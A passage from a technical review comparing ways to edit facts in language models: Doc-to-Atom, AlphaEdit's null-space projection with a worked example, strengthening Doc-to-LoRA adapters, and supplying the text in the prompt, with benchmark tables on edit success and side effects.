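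It is also unclear which part of the system produces the refusals, because Diao and colleagues never removed the penalty, the unanswerable questions or the router. The closest they came to an ablation was retraining Doc-to-LoRA on the atoms instead of the original text. This raised its average F1 on answerable questions by 0.9 points on Gemma and 0.5 on Qwen, but had no consistent effect on refusals.

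On answerable questions, Doc-to-Atom's average F1 on Gemma was 38.0, about the same as the released Doc-to-LoRA's 37.9. It did better on most long documents but worse on SQuAD, where it scored 59.7 to Doc-to-LoRA's 73.2. Diao and colleagues emphasise a much larger lead over versions of Doc-to-LoRA that they retrained, but those versions scored under 20 on SQuAD and may not have been trained for long enough. On Gemma, Doc-to-Atom took 2.1 seconds to process a document and needed 13 gigabytes of extra memory, while Doc-to-LoRA took 0.3 seconds and needed 24 gigabytes. The times appear to leave out splitting the document into atoms.

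### Keeping the update away from protected inputs

Instead of checking each question, an editor can compute the update so that certain inputs don't trigger it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with a projection. Put the layer's inputs for the facts to be protected in the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ leaves the layer's output for all of them unchanged if

(W + Δ)K = WK, which means ΔK = 0.

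To find such updates, take the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. These are perpendicular directions that the matrix only stretches, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector u of length one,

λ = uᵀKKᵀu = |Kᵀu|².

The entries of Kᵀu are the dot products of u with the protected inputs. So λ is zero exactly when u is at right angles to every one of them. Collect the eigenvectors with λ = 0 in the columns of a matrix U and let P = UUᵀ. Then UᵀK = 0, hence PK = 0, and for any update Δ at all,

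(ΔP)K = Δ(PK) = 0.

For a low-rank adapter, BAP = B(AP), so the projection P changes only A and never raises the rank. The same step could be applied to a generated adapter, though it would protect only the inputs in K.

A small example shows the drawback of the projection. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the protected vectors are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). KKᵀ has eigenvalues 25, 25 and 0, and P keeps only the third entry of any vector. The edit's target is k = (4, 0, 3), so Pk = (0, 0, 3). The percentages below are shares of the output change the edit is meant to make on the target.

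| Input | Smallest unrestricted update | Same update, then projected | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 3), the target | 100% | 36% | 90% |
| (5, 0, 0), protected | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 0, 5), not protected | 60% | 60% | 150% |

Projecting a finished update keeps |Pk|²/|k|² of its effect on the target, here 9/25. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes AlphaEdit in this form, as a finished MEMIT update multiplied by P, and notes that edits lose strength when their key overlaps the protected directions. Fang and colleagues' own version builds the projection into the calculation. For one edit with a wanted change r, it minimises

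|ΔPk − r|² + |ΔP|²,

which delivers |Pk|²/(|Pk|² + 1) of r, or 9/10 in the example. But the update now has to achieve nearly everything through the one direction that is still available, so it must be larger in that direction. The unprotected input (0, 0, 5) gets one and a half times the change intended for the target, up from 60% without any protection. If the target had been (4, 3, 0), which lies entirely within the protected directions, Pk would be zero and no edit would be possible.

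An exact projection would be too strict for a real model. The usual K has 100,000 columns, drawn from facts in Wikipedia. The layer has far fewer inputs than that, so hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which gives the edit some room to change the weights but makes the protection only approximate. The table shows their results on CounterFact after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

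| Model | Edits that succeeded, MEMIT | Edits that succeeded, AlphaEdit | Neighbours correct, unedited | Neighbours correct, MEMIT | Neighbours correct, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 98.6% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT, but it still alters neighbouring facts. On Llama-3-8B, the share that kept their old answer fell by more than 21 points. The proof covers only inputs in K, and only if the eigenvalues are exactly zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a projection estimated from a finite sample leaks, and that the leak adds up over successive edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the protected space comes from one fixed sample and that successive edits have to share the limited number of dimensions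 left over. Fang and colleagues found no loss of general ability after 3,000 edits, but AlphaEdit did collapse when other researchers used longer or less carefully batched sequences.

AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so the projection may not explain all of its success. *FisherEdit* (2026) treats the projection, the strength of that penalty and the eigenvalue cutoff as separate possible causes. Adding the projection alone to MEMIT and two other editors improved their editing scores by an average of 28% and their general abilities by 43%, which is some direct evidence that the projection helps.

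The projection adds little computation at run time. It doesn't depend on the edit, so an operator computes it once for each layer. The system also doesn't need to check each question as it arrives, but without that check it can't detect questions that the sample failed to protect.

### Setting the strength

Weakening an adapter should reduce its side effects, but Doc-to-LoRA's adapters are often too weak to replace a fact that the model knows well. Cheng and colleagues therefore strengthen them. For each layer, they multiply the norm of A by the norm of B, then scale up A in the layers with the largest products. The simpler of their two methods multiplies A by 1.75 in the top quarter of layers for every question. The other, the strengthened adapter described earlier, doubles A in a third of the layers when the frozen model answers confidently (without a phrase such as "I don't know").

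When a document contradicted a well-known fact, the second method raised success from 46.4% to 71.0% on Gemma and from 53.6% to 72.5% on Mistral. For moderately well-known facts, success on Gemma rose from 55.7% to 83.6%. Recall of new facts stayed at about 97%. Cheng and colleagues had tuned the settings on this benchmark, but success also rose from 50.0% to 76.7% on 30 new questions. When one document contradicted three well-known facts at once, the stronger adapter replaced 8 of 18, compared with 3 for the ordinary one.

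The choice of layers matters more as the strength increases. The table shows results for Gemma, and its last two columns give F1 on SQuAD questions about the document itself.

| Strength | Well-known facts replaced, top quarter of layers | SQuAD, top quarter | SQuAD, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 1.75 | 60.9% | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 64.2 | 47.5 |

Strengthening the edit by scaling up A conflicts with locality because doubling A doubles BAx for every input, including inputs unrelated to the document. If the later layers pass the change on proportionally, the adapter can then overturn correct answers whose lead over the alternatives is twice as large.

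Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on unrelated questions. Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell from 28.0% with the ordinary adapter to 23.3% with the first method and 20.2% with the second, though Mistral's didn't fall. These questions are all far from the document's subject, so the scores don't measure the effect on neighbouring facts.

The second method also uses the wrong test, because it doubles the adapter whenever the frozen model seems confident, including on every unrelated question the model can already answer. The relevance gate prevents this, so using a stronger adapter requires a good scope check. Querying the frozen model first also increases the time per question by about 60%.

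### Putting the text in the prompt

When an edit exists only as text in a prompt, the frozen model gives its usual answer to any question sent without that text. The operator still has to decide which questions to send with the text, but a wrong decision may do less harm than it would with an adapter. In Charakorn and colleagues' test with irrelevant texts, the frozen model did better with the text in its prompt than with the adapter that Doc-to-LoRA made from it.

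| What the test measured | Edited system | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC: success on harder questions, T5 | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Doc-to-Atom: average F1, Gemma | 38.0 | 48.8 |
| Doc-to-Atom: average F1, Qwen | 35.7 | 52.2 |
| Strengthened Doc-to-LoRA: contradicted facts, Gemma | 76.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to trust the document | 76.9% | 99.2% |

SERAC's large advantage is probably due largely to the T5 model it was compared with, which made poor use of text in its prompt. More recent models use such text far better. Mistral followed the document on 98.3% of contradicted facts without any instruction to do so. Gemma needed an instruction, but one sentence helped more than any change to the adapter's strength. Cheng and colleagues object that the person writing the instruction has to know that there is a conflict. An operator making a deliberate correction normally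 does know, but it would be risky to tell the model to trust every document in a large collection when some of them are wrong.

Derehag also found that Gemma answered more accurately with the passage in its prompt. When a prompt and an adapter disagreed, the model that Zheng and colleagues tested followed the prompt about twice as often as the adapter. The SoLA and AlphaEdit papers don't include a prompt among the methods they compare.

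The adapter's remaining advantage is that it saves computation, since the model has to process the text in a prompt for every question that uses it. The saving is largest for a long document that many questions need, and negligible for a one-sentence correction.

Adding Doc-to-Atom's adapters when the document was already in Gemma's prompt raised average F1 from 48.8 to 51.1. Some of that gain may come from the general reading habit that Pulici and colleagues found in adapters for Wikipedia articles. Diao and colleagues didn't try adapters from the wrong document, so their results can't rule this out. The adapters also lowered some scores, including TriviaQA, which fell from 86.7 to 78.8 even with the full text in the prompt.
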